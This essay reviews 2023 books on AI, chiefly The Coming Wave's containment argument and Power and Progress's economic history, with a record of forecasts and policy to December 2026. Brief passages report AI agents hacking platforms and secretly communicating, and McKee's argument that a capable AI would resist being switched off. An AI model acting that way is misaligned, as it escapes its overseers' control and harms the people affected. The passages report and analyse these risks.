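# The 2023 books on AI, power and risk

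## The books, their authors and their readers

In 2023 artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of general debate, and several authors wrote books for general readers about what it would do to power, work and safety. Three of those books each have one central idea. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, ask whether states and companies can contain AI, meaning monitor, curtail, control and if necessary shut it down. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress*, treat the direction of technology as a social choice that decides who gains from it. Reid Hoffman (2023), in *Impromptu*, presents AI as an amplifier, a tool that extends what people can do more than it replaces them.

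### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The products that started the debate were large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. During training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word from the text before it. It replies to a user's request by making these predictions one after another.

Hoffman uses a simple test to show what this method can and cannot do. If asked for the fifth sentence of the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's 1863 speech, ChatGPT will probably return a different sentence from the speech. He expects the ninth, because writers quote it so often that it appears many times in the training text. When he asked GPT-4, the next model, it numbered the opening sentences and picked the right one. Hoffman describes both models as prediction machines without human understanding, which gave his readers little help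 in guessing what the next version could do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Hoffman's account it had more than a million registered users within five days and a hundred million monthly users by the start of February, and in January Microsoft announced that it would add $10 billion to the $1 billion it had already put into OpenAI. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 1 and 2 November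 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models.

### The three books and four others

*Impromptu* came first. Apple Books gives its release date as 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 was released. Hoffman had been using the model since July 2022. In his announcement, which Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4?* (2023) reproduced the next day, he said that as far as he knew *Impromptu* was the first book written with GPT-4. He published it through a company called Dallepedia LLC, and his venture capital firm, Greylock, also offered the full text free. In ten chapters on subjects such as education, justice, journalism and work, Hoffman types requests, prints the model's replies and comments on them. He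 calls the result a travelogue and expected it to date quickly. His thesis is that people at every skill level will do more and better work with such tools.

The John Murray imprint published *Power and Progress* in Britain on 18 May 2023, according to Hachette UK's page for the book, and PublicAffairs published it in the United States. The book is an economic history of more than 500 pages, covering medieval farming through to machine learning. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only when a society chooses to use it that way, and that those with power usually make the choice.

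Crown published *The Coming Wave* in the United States on 5 September 2023, the date in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Coming Wave*, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain. Bhaskar, the co-author, is a writer and publisher, but the book speaks in Suleyman's first person throughout, apart from a short prologue that an AI wrote. It opens with a glossary and moves from the history of inventions to a ten-step plan. The thesis is a deliberate bind: containing AI and synthetic biology looks impossible, and states and companies must nevertheless find a way to do it. (Synthetic biology is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones.)

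Suleyman and Bhaskar class both as general-purpose technologies. Economists use the term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads through most of the economy and changes many others. Electricity first provided light, but over decades factory owners also replaced the single steam engine that drove all their machines with a motor for each one, and rearranged the floor to suit the work. The effects of such a technology depend on what many users decide to do with it, so it is hard to forecast and hard to regulate as a single thing. Suleyman and Bhaskar use "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology based on a new general-purpose technology. Hoffman likewise placed AI in a line with fire, the wheel, the printing press and electricity at an event in October 2023, according to the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023).

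Four other 2023 books bear on these arguments. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes how the United States and China compete over data, computing power, talent and institutions. Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* explains to lay readers why people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. *Blood in the Machine*, by the journalist Brian Merchant, retells the revolt of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as a precedent for resistance to technology companies. In *Unmasking AI*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini recounts how she found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

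### What the authors had at stake

Suleyman wrote about the AI industry from inside it. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software, and Google bought the company in 2014. In December 2019 he left to become a vice-president at Google. The Hindu reports that staff had complained about him and later received an email conceding that his leadership "fell short". In March 2022 he founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and the scientist Karén Simonyan, and the company made Pi, a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. In June 2023, less than three months before *The Coming Wave* appeared, Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Brian Solis' *Microsoft's pseudo acquisition of Inflection AI and what it means* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, lists the investors as Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates, Hoffman and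 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Suleyman, who had written a book on containing AI, left Inflection in March 2024 to run the consumer AI business at Microsoft, one of the largest companies selling AI. Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's staff. It paid Inflection $650 million to license its technology, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, according to GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft*.

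He openly calls himself "biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters", and he lists financial reward among the forces that drive AI forward whatever regulators do. The bias probably does not affect everything he writes equally. A founder who is raising money gains when readers believe that AI will change everything, which is a reason to trust his forecasts of speed and scale less. He has less obvious reason to tell readers that his own product needs strict control, unless he expects the rules to restrict his rivals more than him.

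Hoffman's interests were wider still. He co-founded LinkedIn, was one of OpenAI's first funders and sat on its board until March 2023, the month *Impromptu* came out. Dastin reported in *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board* that Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest, because Greylock was backing companies that paid OpenAI for its tools. The people who spoke to Semafor for *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had insisted that he go. Both accounts could be true, since Altman may have had the same conflicts in mind. Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. So when he wrote about GPT-4, he had money or a board seat in its maker, OpenAI, in Microsoft and in a start-up that competed with OpenAI. He tells readers about the early funding in the main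 text and about the Microsoft seat in a footnote.

These ties also affect how much weight the praise for *The Coming Wave* deserves. Hoffman calls it "the best analysis yet of what AI means for the future of humanity". The publisher identifies him on the book's website as co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection, so an attentive visitor can see that he is praising his business partner. The paperback identifies him only as co-founder of LinkedIn. Gates and Schmidt also praised the book, and both the website and the paperback describe them as a co-founder of Microsoft and a former chief executive of Google without mentioning that they invested in the author's company. All three may well have meant what they wrote, but their praise is poor evidence of how independent readers received the book. Praise from Daniel Kahneman or Anne Applebaum, who also endorsed it, would be better evidence.

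Acemoglu and Johnson, both professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a stake in a theory. Acemoglu had spent years working with the economist Pascual Restrepo on when machines replace workers and when they make workers more valuable, and the economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, describes *Power and Progress* as a reading of history through that theory. Scholars with a theory can be as partial as founders with a company, but in a different way, since they may be tempted to find the theory confirmed in every century. In October 2024 the two men shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson of the University of Chicago for research on how political and economic institutions form and affect prosperity, most of which was much older than the book. Hachette UK now uses the prize to advertise the book, and a buyer could easily mistake the award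 for an endorsement of its claims about AI.

### Sales, prizes and influence

All three books sold well enough for there to be some record of it. *The Coming Wave* was a New York Times and Sunday Times bestseller, in September 2023 according to Penguin. The economist Tyler Cowen introduced *Impromptu* as a Wall Street Journal bestseller when he interviewed Hoffman that May for Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023). Bestseller lists rank books against others sold the same week, so they are only a rough guide to the number of readers, and the free edition of *Impromptu* makes its readership harder to estimate.

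Prize juries and newspapers also noticed the books. *The Coming Wave* was one of six books shortlisted for the Financial Times business book award, according to Schroders (2023), the award's co-sponsor. *Power and Progress* was longlisted, and the winner was Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong*, a book about learning from failure. The judges look for the "most compelling and enjoyable insight" into business, so a book can do well even if its predictions are wrong. *Power and Progress* was also longlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize and shortlisted for the Lionel Gelber Prize. According to its publisher, *The Coming Wave* was a book of the year in the Economist, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Prospect and the Sunday Times.

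The most prominent recommendation came in December 2024, when Bill Gates put *The Coming Wave* on his holiday reading list and called it the best book for understanding the rise of AI (Hetzner, 2024, *Bill Gates wants to help 'make sense of the world around you'*). By then its author was running the AI division of Microsoft, which Gates co-founded. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* quotes Gates as saying that he recommends the book more than any other on AI, including to heads of state.

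That is about as close as the evidence comes to governments, and a head of state who is recommended a book still has to read it and act on it. The politicians who praise *The Coming Wave* on its website, among them Al Gore, David Miliband, Ehud Barak and Kevin Rudd, are listed there under offices they had already left. Hoffman told Cowen that he had advised Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the case for slowing down was dangerous. But an investor of his standing would have had those conversations without writing a book. The same goes for Suleyman, who went to the White House in July 2023 as head of Inflection, one of seven companies that agreed to voluntary safety commitments, about six weeks before *The Coming Wave* was published. Crediting a book with a policy would take stronger evidence, such as an official citing it while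 drafting a rule.

Nine months after *Power and Progress* came out, Smith wrote in a review that he was not sure he had once heard anyone refer to the book or to any idea in it. He had expected it to become a handbook for people who worry about automation, as Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* had for people who worry about inequality. He calls the observation anecdotal. It rests on his own conversations, some of them at San Francisco technology events, where a book so critical of technology founders might not come up much. He also thought the book was weak, although Johnson is a friend of his, and suspected that it had arrived too late to stand out among so many other warnings about AI. Yet the same review opens by saying that *Power and Progress* was on practically every list of the most important business books of 2023.

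## Containment: the argument of The Coming Wave

In Suleyman and Bhaskar's glossary, containment covers everything from monitoring a technology to shutting it down. Their third chapter, part of which appeared online as *From the Page* (2025), extends this to every stage of development and use, and includes preventing a technology from spreading. A safety filter on a chatbot or a law that nobody can enforce would not meet this demanding standard.

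Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, compares containment with the American policy of the same name, which grew out of the diplomat George Kennan's 1946 telegram urging Washington to resist Soviet expansion. He points out that people adopt AI willingly because it promises wealth and cures. A government that wants to contain it therefore has to restrain its own citizens and companies as well as its rivals.

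The containment problem is the tendency of technologies to spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. Suleyman gives the example of Thomas Edison, who built the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers unintentionally damaged the ozone layer by using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

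1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, so they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology have four features that make them harder to contain than earlier technologies.
3. Rivalry between states, profit and an open research culture will keep people developing them whatever regulators do.
4. The nation-state, which would have to do most of the containing, gets weaker as they spread.
5. So containment does not look possible.

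### Do technologies always spread?

Suleyman and Bhaskar claim that almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the aeroplane, has become cheaper and spread widely. They count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, according to Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University. Attempts to stop them mostly failed. The Ottoman Empire, for example, tried to restrict printing in Arabic script and eventually gave up.

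This evidence is skewed, because a list of general-purpose technologies by definition excludes any that failed to spread through the economy. Supersonic passenger flight, for example, worked, but airlines abandoned it in 2003. CFCs are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out and largely succeeded. Those governments had an advantage that regulators of AI lack, since chemical companies could sell substitutes that did the same job.

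Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, object to the wave metaphor in the book's title. They think professional historians of technology would call it simplistic, and it makes any attempt at restriction look like fighting the tide. Suleyman and Bhaskar partly answer this when they write that the harm a technology does to society comes from how people govern and use it and is not intrinsic to the technology. But they also call expansion "the inherent nature of technology", and it is hard to hold both views without explaining which effects come from technology's nature and which from governance.

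Shapiro doubted that this wave would keep coming. AI research had gone through "winters", long periods when progress stalled and funders withdrew, and another would have given societies time to adapt. None had arrived by December 2026. He also argued that law and public opinion can stop particular uses of a technology, and this point has held up better. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls, and Shapiro knew of no similar case afterwards.

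### The four features

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the features asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a few people can do damage out of proportion to their numbers or money. The book's most frightening example is an engineered virus. Shapiro reports the book's estimate that a virus with a 4% transmissibility rate and a 50% fatality rate could kill more than a billion people within months. In the past, a group needed an army or an industry to threaten a state. Mitcham and Fuchs read the book as warning that a local laboratory or a laptop could soon be enough.

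Hyper-evolution means that developers improve and adapt these technologies very quickly. Software teams can test a change and try another within days, while a legislature may need years to write a rule. Omni-use means that one system has a great many uses. A model that helps a chemist look for medicines may also help someone look for poisons, and a regulator who bans the model to stop the search for poisons also loses its help in finding medicines. Autonomy means that systems increasingly act without a person approving each step, so even their makers may not know what they will do.

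Worley thinks the book overstates the threat by dwelling on worst cases and neglecting the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. He is right about the emphasis, although Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that each catastrophe may be unlikely. Their case rests on the size of the loss, and a low probability does not make an estimate of that size alarmist. However, they do not give the probability, which a reader would need to compare these dangers with others. Shapiro compares them with climate change, which was already doing harm when he wrote.

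### Rivalry and the weakened state

Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* supports the claim that rivalry drives development. In his account, American and Chinese leaders both see AI as a source of military and economic power. He warns of a race to the bottom on safety, in which armed forces field systems before testing them properly because they expect the other side to do the same.

But his account also complicates the claim, because rivalry can give a government a motive to hold a technology back, at least from its rival. Computing power is one of his four battlegrounds, and the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. The US government restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022, eleven months before *The Coming Wave* came out.

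Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal, question whether states have to compete at all. They argue that competition follows from how leaders of sovereign states see the world, and that these leaders could choose détente. They accept most of the book's diagnosis but reject its reliance on the nation-state, because no single country can contain a technology that almost anyone will be able to use. In their view, containment would require states to give up some sovereignty.

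The Coming Wave already offers part of an answer by calling for international treaties. Khooshabeh and Underwood want to go further, possibly as far as world government. Their solution would better suit the scale of the problem, but it would require even more from governments that Suleyman and Bhaskar already consider too weak.

*The Coming Wave* describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens give the state a monopoly on force, and the state keeps order and provides services in return. Cyberattacks, misinformation, job losses and accidents would all make it harder for the state to keep its side. In a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, Suleyman calls regulation alone "the classic pessimism-averse answer", because governments already face declining trust, inequality and polarised politics.

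One step in this argument looks doubtful. *The Coming Wave* predicts that a jobs recession will destroy tax revenue just when people need welfare most. A reviewer on the forum GreaterWrong replies that many governments coped with a sudden loss of jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a year, and that a large AI workforce would create wealth to tax. Whether governments would manage to tax that wealth depends on politics.

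### The dilemma and the narrow path

If the technologies spread freely, someone may eventually cause a catastrophe with them. If governments try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, the result is a dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that stopping development would not solve the problem either, because no state or company will give up such advantages alone, and societies that stagnate technologically tend to collapse. They call this the dilemma. The narrow path is a course between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia, and they think it gets narrower as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful.

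*The Coming Wave* also predicts that power will concentrate and disperse at the same time. Training the most capable models takes money and computing power that few organisations have, which favours giant companies and authoritarian governments. Using a finished model is far cheaper, so small groups gain abilities that only large organisations used to have.

Containment is harder because power moves both toward large companies and toward small groups. A government could license a few large developers to keep dangerous models away from small groups, but this would strengthen those developers. If it instead encouraged open access to weaken them, it would be unable to recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

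### The ten steps

The plan works outwards from computer code and DNA to international treaties. Mitcham and Fuchs go through all ten steps:

1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" of research on AI safety and biosafety.
2. Audits: checks that safety measures work as intended.
3. Choke points: controls that slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: critics of the technology should help to build it.
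5. Businesses: companies should pursue a public purpose alongside profit.
6. Governments: states should build technology, set standards and employ their own experts.
7. Alliances: countries should agree on common limits.
8. Culture: researchers and engineers should take containment seriously and be open about failures.
9. Movements: the public should organise to demand it.
10. Coherence: the other nine should reinforce one another.

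Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* judges the steps generally sensible. Worley calls most, if not all, of them "grandiose and largely unattainable", citing bureaucracy and cost. Both can be right, since governments and companies may be unable to carry out a sensible measure.

Suleyman calls for an Apollo programme for AI safety. Mitcham and Fuchs borrow a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. NASA's engineers knew what success would look like and faced no opposition on the moon. AI safety has no agreed definition of success. The GreaterWrong reviewer thinks a large central project could suit areas where researchers agree on what they want, such as understanding how models work internally, but elsewhere might discourage the unusual approaches that turn out to matter. Suleyman also wants companies to spend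 20% of their research budgets on safety. Shapiro objects that the book gives them no reason to divert money from getting products to market.

Audits are more concrete. Outside experts would test a model for dangerous abilities, examine the developer's safeguards and report their findings to someone with the power to act. Any of these steps can fail. In September 2026 Suleyman called on leading laboratories to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. He also named the obstacles to placing evaluators inside the companies: finding a neutral body, deciding what its staff would do, setting a start date and settling the details with regulators (interview in Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*). A government would have had to answer much the same questions in 2023.

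Governments can use scarce inputs as choke points. Developers of the most advanced AI models, for example, need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that controls the export of those chips can slow them down. *The Coming Wave* claims only that choke points would slow the wave of new technology in some areas and for some time. The delay is useful if others spend it on safety research and regulation, but a country cut off from foreign chips also has a stronger reason to make its own.

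Suleyman models his proposed alliances on nuclear treaties. Inspectors can look for nuclear material and the large plants that produce it, but anyone can copy a trained AI model in secret. Shapiro complains that the book does not explain how states would enforce such an agreement, and he dislikes its hint that they might need "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". Such censorship would be a step towards the surveillance dystopia that the narrow path is supposed to avoid.

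### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The first chapter ends with the statement that containment is not, on the face of it, possible, and that for everyone's sake it must be. This fails as logic because needing something does not make it possible, just as a patient may need a cure that does not exist. And if "must" expresses a duty, literal impossibility would remove that duty, because people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do.

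A more charitable reading depends on the phrase "on the face of it". Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containment *appears* impossible, and that they would like nothing more than to be proved wrong. On this reading, they claim that containment will fail under present incentives and institutions, and their ten steps are an attempt to change both. Even if the attempt is unlikely to succeed, it makes sense if success would prevent an enormous loss and trying would not do comparable harm. The book makes a good case that the loss could be enormous, but a much weaker one that the ten steps would improve the odds, or that governments would stop short of mass surveillance once they had started.

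Suleyman thinks others resist his conclusion because of pessimism aversion, the habit of dismissing accounts that seem too dark. He traces the idea to a seminar shortly before the pandemic, where a professor showed how cheap machines for making DNA had become and warned that one person could probably kill a billion people. The audience, including Suleyman, looked for reasons to disbelieve the warning and then went to dinner. At an earlier meeting, he had warned technology founders that AI might put many people out of work, and they had responded with blank stares.

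People do avoid frightening thoughts, and the seminar is a believable example, but the founders also gave reasons for their doubts. They asked why economic statistics showed no sign of what Suleyman described, and they expected new demand to create new jobs. Attributing their doubts to pessimism aversion does not answer these arguments. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman's own hope for global rules is a case of pessimism aversion.

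Shapiro finds a different inconsistency. If Suleyman expects AI to solve climate change, Shapiro asks, why couldn't it solve containment too? He jokes that readers could ignore the ten steps and ask ChatGPT-5, -6 or -7 instead. The problems do differ, because opponents of containment can use AI too, whereas a better battery works even if someone wants it to fail. But cutting emissions also requires governments and industries to cooperate, and Suleyman worries much less about the politics there. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and three months later Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could keep a superintelligence safe.

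### AI with goals of its own

*The Coming Wave* is mostly about people who use AI to do harm, or who fail to foresee its effects. McKee's *Uncontrollable* concentrates on AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a system towards a measurable target that differs slightly from what they want. A very capable system may find ways to reach that target that they would never have approved. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the target afterwards.

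Export controls and treaties are aimed at people who want a technology. If the technology can plan around its restrictions, the developer has to contain it before anyone has stolen or misused it. Suleyman and Bhaskar recommend avoiding autonomous and self-improving AI, but the GreaterWrong reviewer counted only one sentence on the subject. In an interview when the book came out, Suleyman said he expected AI that follows its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years.

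It took about three years. Herrera reports that by September 2026, AI agents had hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had secretly communicated with one another.

### The record to December 2026

The book's boldest dated forecast was that within three years AI would probably match people "across a very wide range of tasks". That period ended in September 2026, counting from publication. The forecast was broadly right for work done on a computer. By then, models wrote code and did mathematics as well as human experts. In medicine, Suleyman says that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, and that human doctors solved about 20% at best. The puzzles are unusually hard cases, so they don't represent a doctor's ordinary work, but the gap is large. The forecast did not cover every task,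 and its vague wording made it easier to meet.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also made a more exact prediction, which was less accurate. They proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon within a few months. They expected a system to pass with minor human help within about a year, and without help in three to five years. The first date passed in 2024 without a public demonstration.

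In February 2026, Suleyman expected AI to automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer within 12 to 18 months. On 7 December, he said that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the newer forecast as allowing slightly more time. It is also a weaker claim, since a model can outperform people at a task long before a company fully automates it.

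Governments have partly taken several of the ten steps. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers give the audit step legal force. The Commission had proposed the underlying law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the five-year wait is good evidence for the book's claim about hyper-evolution.

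In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the two measures together as licensing in practice.

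By forcing the withdrawal, a government shut down two AI models, though for only a few weeks, which counts against a flat claim that containment is impossible. A state can act within days against a company on its territory that runs models on the company's own computers. The government could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded, or to a foreign developer. A treaty is the step that would reach those cases, but by December 2026 no treaty limited the capabilities of AI models.

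### Suleyman's own laboratory

In November 2025 Suleyman set up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control, tends to specialise in fields such as medicine or energy, and has limited autonomy. In the terms of his book, he proposes to give up some omni-use and some autonomy to make the AI easier to contain. He admits that this creates a collective action problem, because less careful developers might move faster.

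Suleyman also separates containment from alignment. Containing a system means securing and controlling it, while aligning it means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. He wrote in a post on X that containment has to come first, or else alignment amounts to "asking nicely" (*Microsoft AI CEO: We're building superintelligence backwards* quotes the post). This order is sensible, since a developer who is wrong about a system's goals can still stop it if the controls work. Containment here means a developer's control over one system, which is narrower than its chief meaning in 2023, a society's control over the spread of a technology. Suleyman still says, however, that every laboratory and government will have to take part.

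Suleyman's promises have become more definite. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he said Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us". A year later he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026). Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The company wrote these rules for itself, and the ban on resisting shutdown works only if training or technical controls make the models obey it.

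Suleyman told the December audience that Microsoft "deliberately" stays two or three months behind the most advanced laboratories because being at the front costs so much. That reason is commercial, and it may not be the only one. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that when the team started, he expected to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models at all. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* accepts that his concern about safety is genuine, but notes that Microsoft's business customers want controllable tools anyway. Restraint has so far required little sacrifice from the company. The pledge would face a real test if Microsoft had a profitable model that it could not control and a competitor was about to release one like it.

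## Who gains from new technology: the argument of Power and Progress

Even if governments managed to contain AI, that would not settle who gets the money it makes. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson take up that question by attacking what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. On this view, a machine lets a firm produce more, so the firm expands and competes for workers, and pay rises. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this often happens but deny that anything guarantees it.

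### Average and marginal productivity

In a June 2023 talk, Acemoglu named two conditions for shared prosperity: technology has to make workers more productive, and institutions have to give workers a chance to benefit (Princeton, 2025). By "more productive" he means marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker adds. Firms compare this with the wage when deciding whether to hire. Average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, can rise while marginal productivity stays the same.

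In an invented example, a warehouse employs 100 packers, who each pack 100 parcels and earn £100 a day. The owner rents a machine that packs 6,000 of the 10,000 daily parcels. Forty packers do the rest by hand and ten people look after the machine, so average output per worker doubles from 100 parcels to 200. But one more packer would still pack only 100 parcels a day, so the owner has no reason to offer more than £100, especially with 50 former packers looking for work.

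Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain when the average and marginal product of labour move together. In the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, A is efficiency and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour equals (1 − α) × Y/L, a constant fraction of the average product. Automation can change that fraction, which falls from 1 to one half in the warehouse.

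The packers might still benefit if cheaper packing brought in enough new orders that the owner had to hire again. New tasks would help them more reliably. Suppose the owner instead bought equipment that let packers inspect and repair returned goods, raising the value an extra packer added from £100 to £150 a day. Packers who could join a union or move to a rival warehouse could demand some of the additional £50. In a town with one warehouse and no union, the owner could keep all of it.

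### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Johnson use the term so-so automation for technology that replaces workers but raises productivity little. Suppose a packing machine replaces 50 workers and cuts a factory's daily wage bill from £10,000 to £5,000. If the machine costs £3,000 a day, the owner saves £2,000. She can spend that money or cut her prices, and either creates some work elsewhere. If the machine costs £4,900 a day, she saves only £100 and may still install it. The same 50 people lose their jobs, but there is almost no new wealth to pay for other work.

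*Power and Progress* gives self-checkout kiosks as one example of automation that works badly. Acemoglu and Johnson expect much AI automation to have the same problem, because people are already good at most of what they do and much of their knowledge depends on context. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans quotes and disputes these passages.

### Choice and power

Power and Progress argues that technology "does not have a preordained direction", and that it has increased inequality largely because of what companies and other powerful actors chose to do with it. Acemoglu and Johnson use electricity as a favourable example. Factories that reorganised around it needed engineers, managers and clerks, who in turn devised new tasks for manual workers, such as welding. After the Second World War, strong unions helped those workers share the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that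 digital technology later had the opposite effect, as companies used software to automate routine work while unions weakened.

Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, whether by force or persuasion. Medieval lords and American slaveholders took the gains from new technology by law and violence. Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French developer of the Suez Canal, persuaded investors and politicians to back a canal through Panama, but the project failed and many workers died. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology founders have a similar power to persuade today.

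Smith complains in Noahpinion that this definition of power explains nothing. If two people want a loaf and "power" means whatever decides who gets it, no outcome could count against the theory. He is right about the definition, but the book's history uses a better one, because a historian can find out who could vote or form a union without first looking at who got rich.

### The handloom weavers

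Britain's early cotton industry is Acemoglu and Johnson's most detailed case, and the figures here come from their 2024 paper. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, so many former spinners took up handloom weaving and earned well until about 1800. The economist David Ricardo probably had this experience in mind when he told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

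Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. A handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a drop of more than half after inflation. Factory workers' pay stayed near 120 pence. Weavers had few other jobs to move to, because machines already did most of the spinning and the new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people. Employers in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's factories. Workers had no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind about machinery.

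The dates only partly fit this story. In 1813 there were around 212,000 handloom weavers, so 2,400 power looms cannot have replaced many of them. Yet the average weekly wage in cotton had already fallen from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Some of the early fall probably came from overcrowding, since the trade was easy to learn and grew from 184,000 weavers in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom better explains what happened later.

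### The Luddites' side

Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* follows some of the people who fought back, including George Mellor, a young Yorkshire cropper. Croppers finished woollen cloth by hand, and owners were bringing in machines to do it. Stocking knitters in the Midlands and some Lancashire weavers had similar grievances. In Merchant's telling, workers first asked Parliament to enforce the old rules of their trades. When that failed, they broke machines, often targeting only owners who cut rates or sold shoddy goods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged Mellor for murdering a mill owner.

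Merchant argues that the Luddites objected to how owners used machines, not to technology itself. The age of the knitting frame supports him, since it had been invented more than two centuries earlier. Acemoglu and Johnson also side with the Luddites, writing that they "were right to worry about knitting frames decimating their livelihoods". Workers without a vote or a legal union had few ways to bargain other than breaking machines, and the army and the courts suppressed that too.

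### Did the whole country lose?

Smith tests the larger claim with estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Between 1770 and 1820, British real wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16%, so pay fell only about 3% behind output in fifty years. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income changed little, and that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Smith concludes that wages rose slowly because productivity grew slowly, at under 0.4% a year.

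These figures seriously weaken the claim that the productivity bandwagon broke down across Britain, though a national average can rise by 12% while hundreds of thousands of weavers lose half their pay. The national figures are also uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson report estimates of real wage growth from 1770 to 1833 ranging from 8% to 40%, depending on which wages and prices a historian uses. There is much stronger evidence that a large trade can suffer for decades while the rest of the country gets slightly richer.

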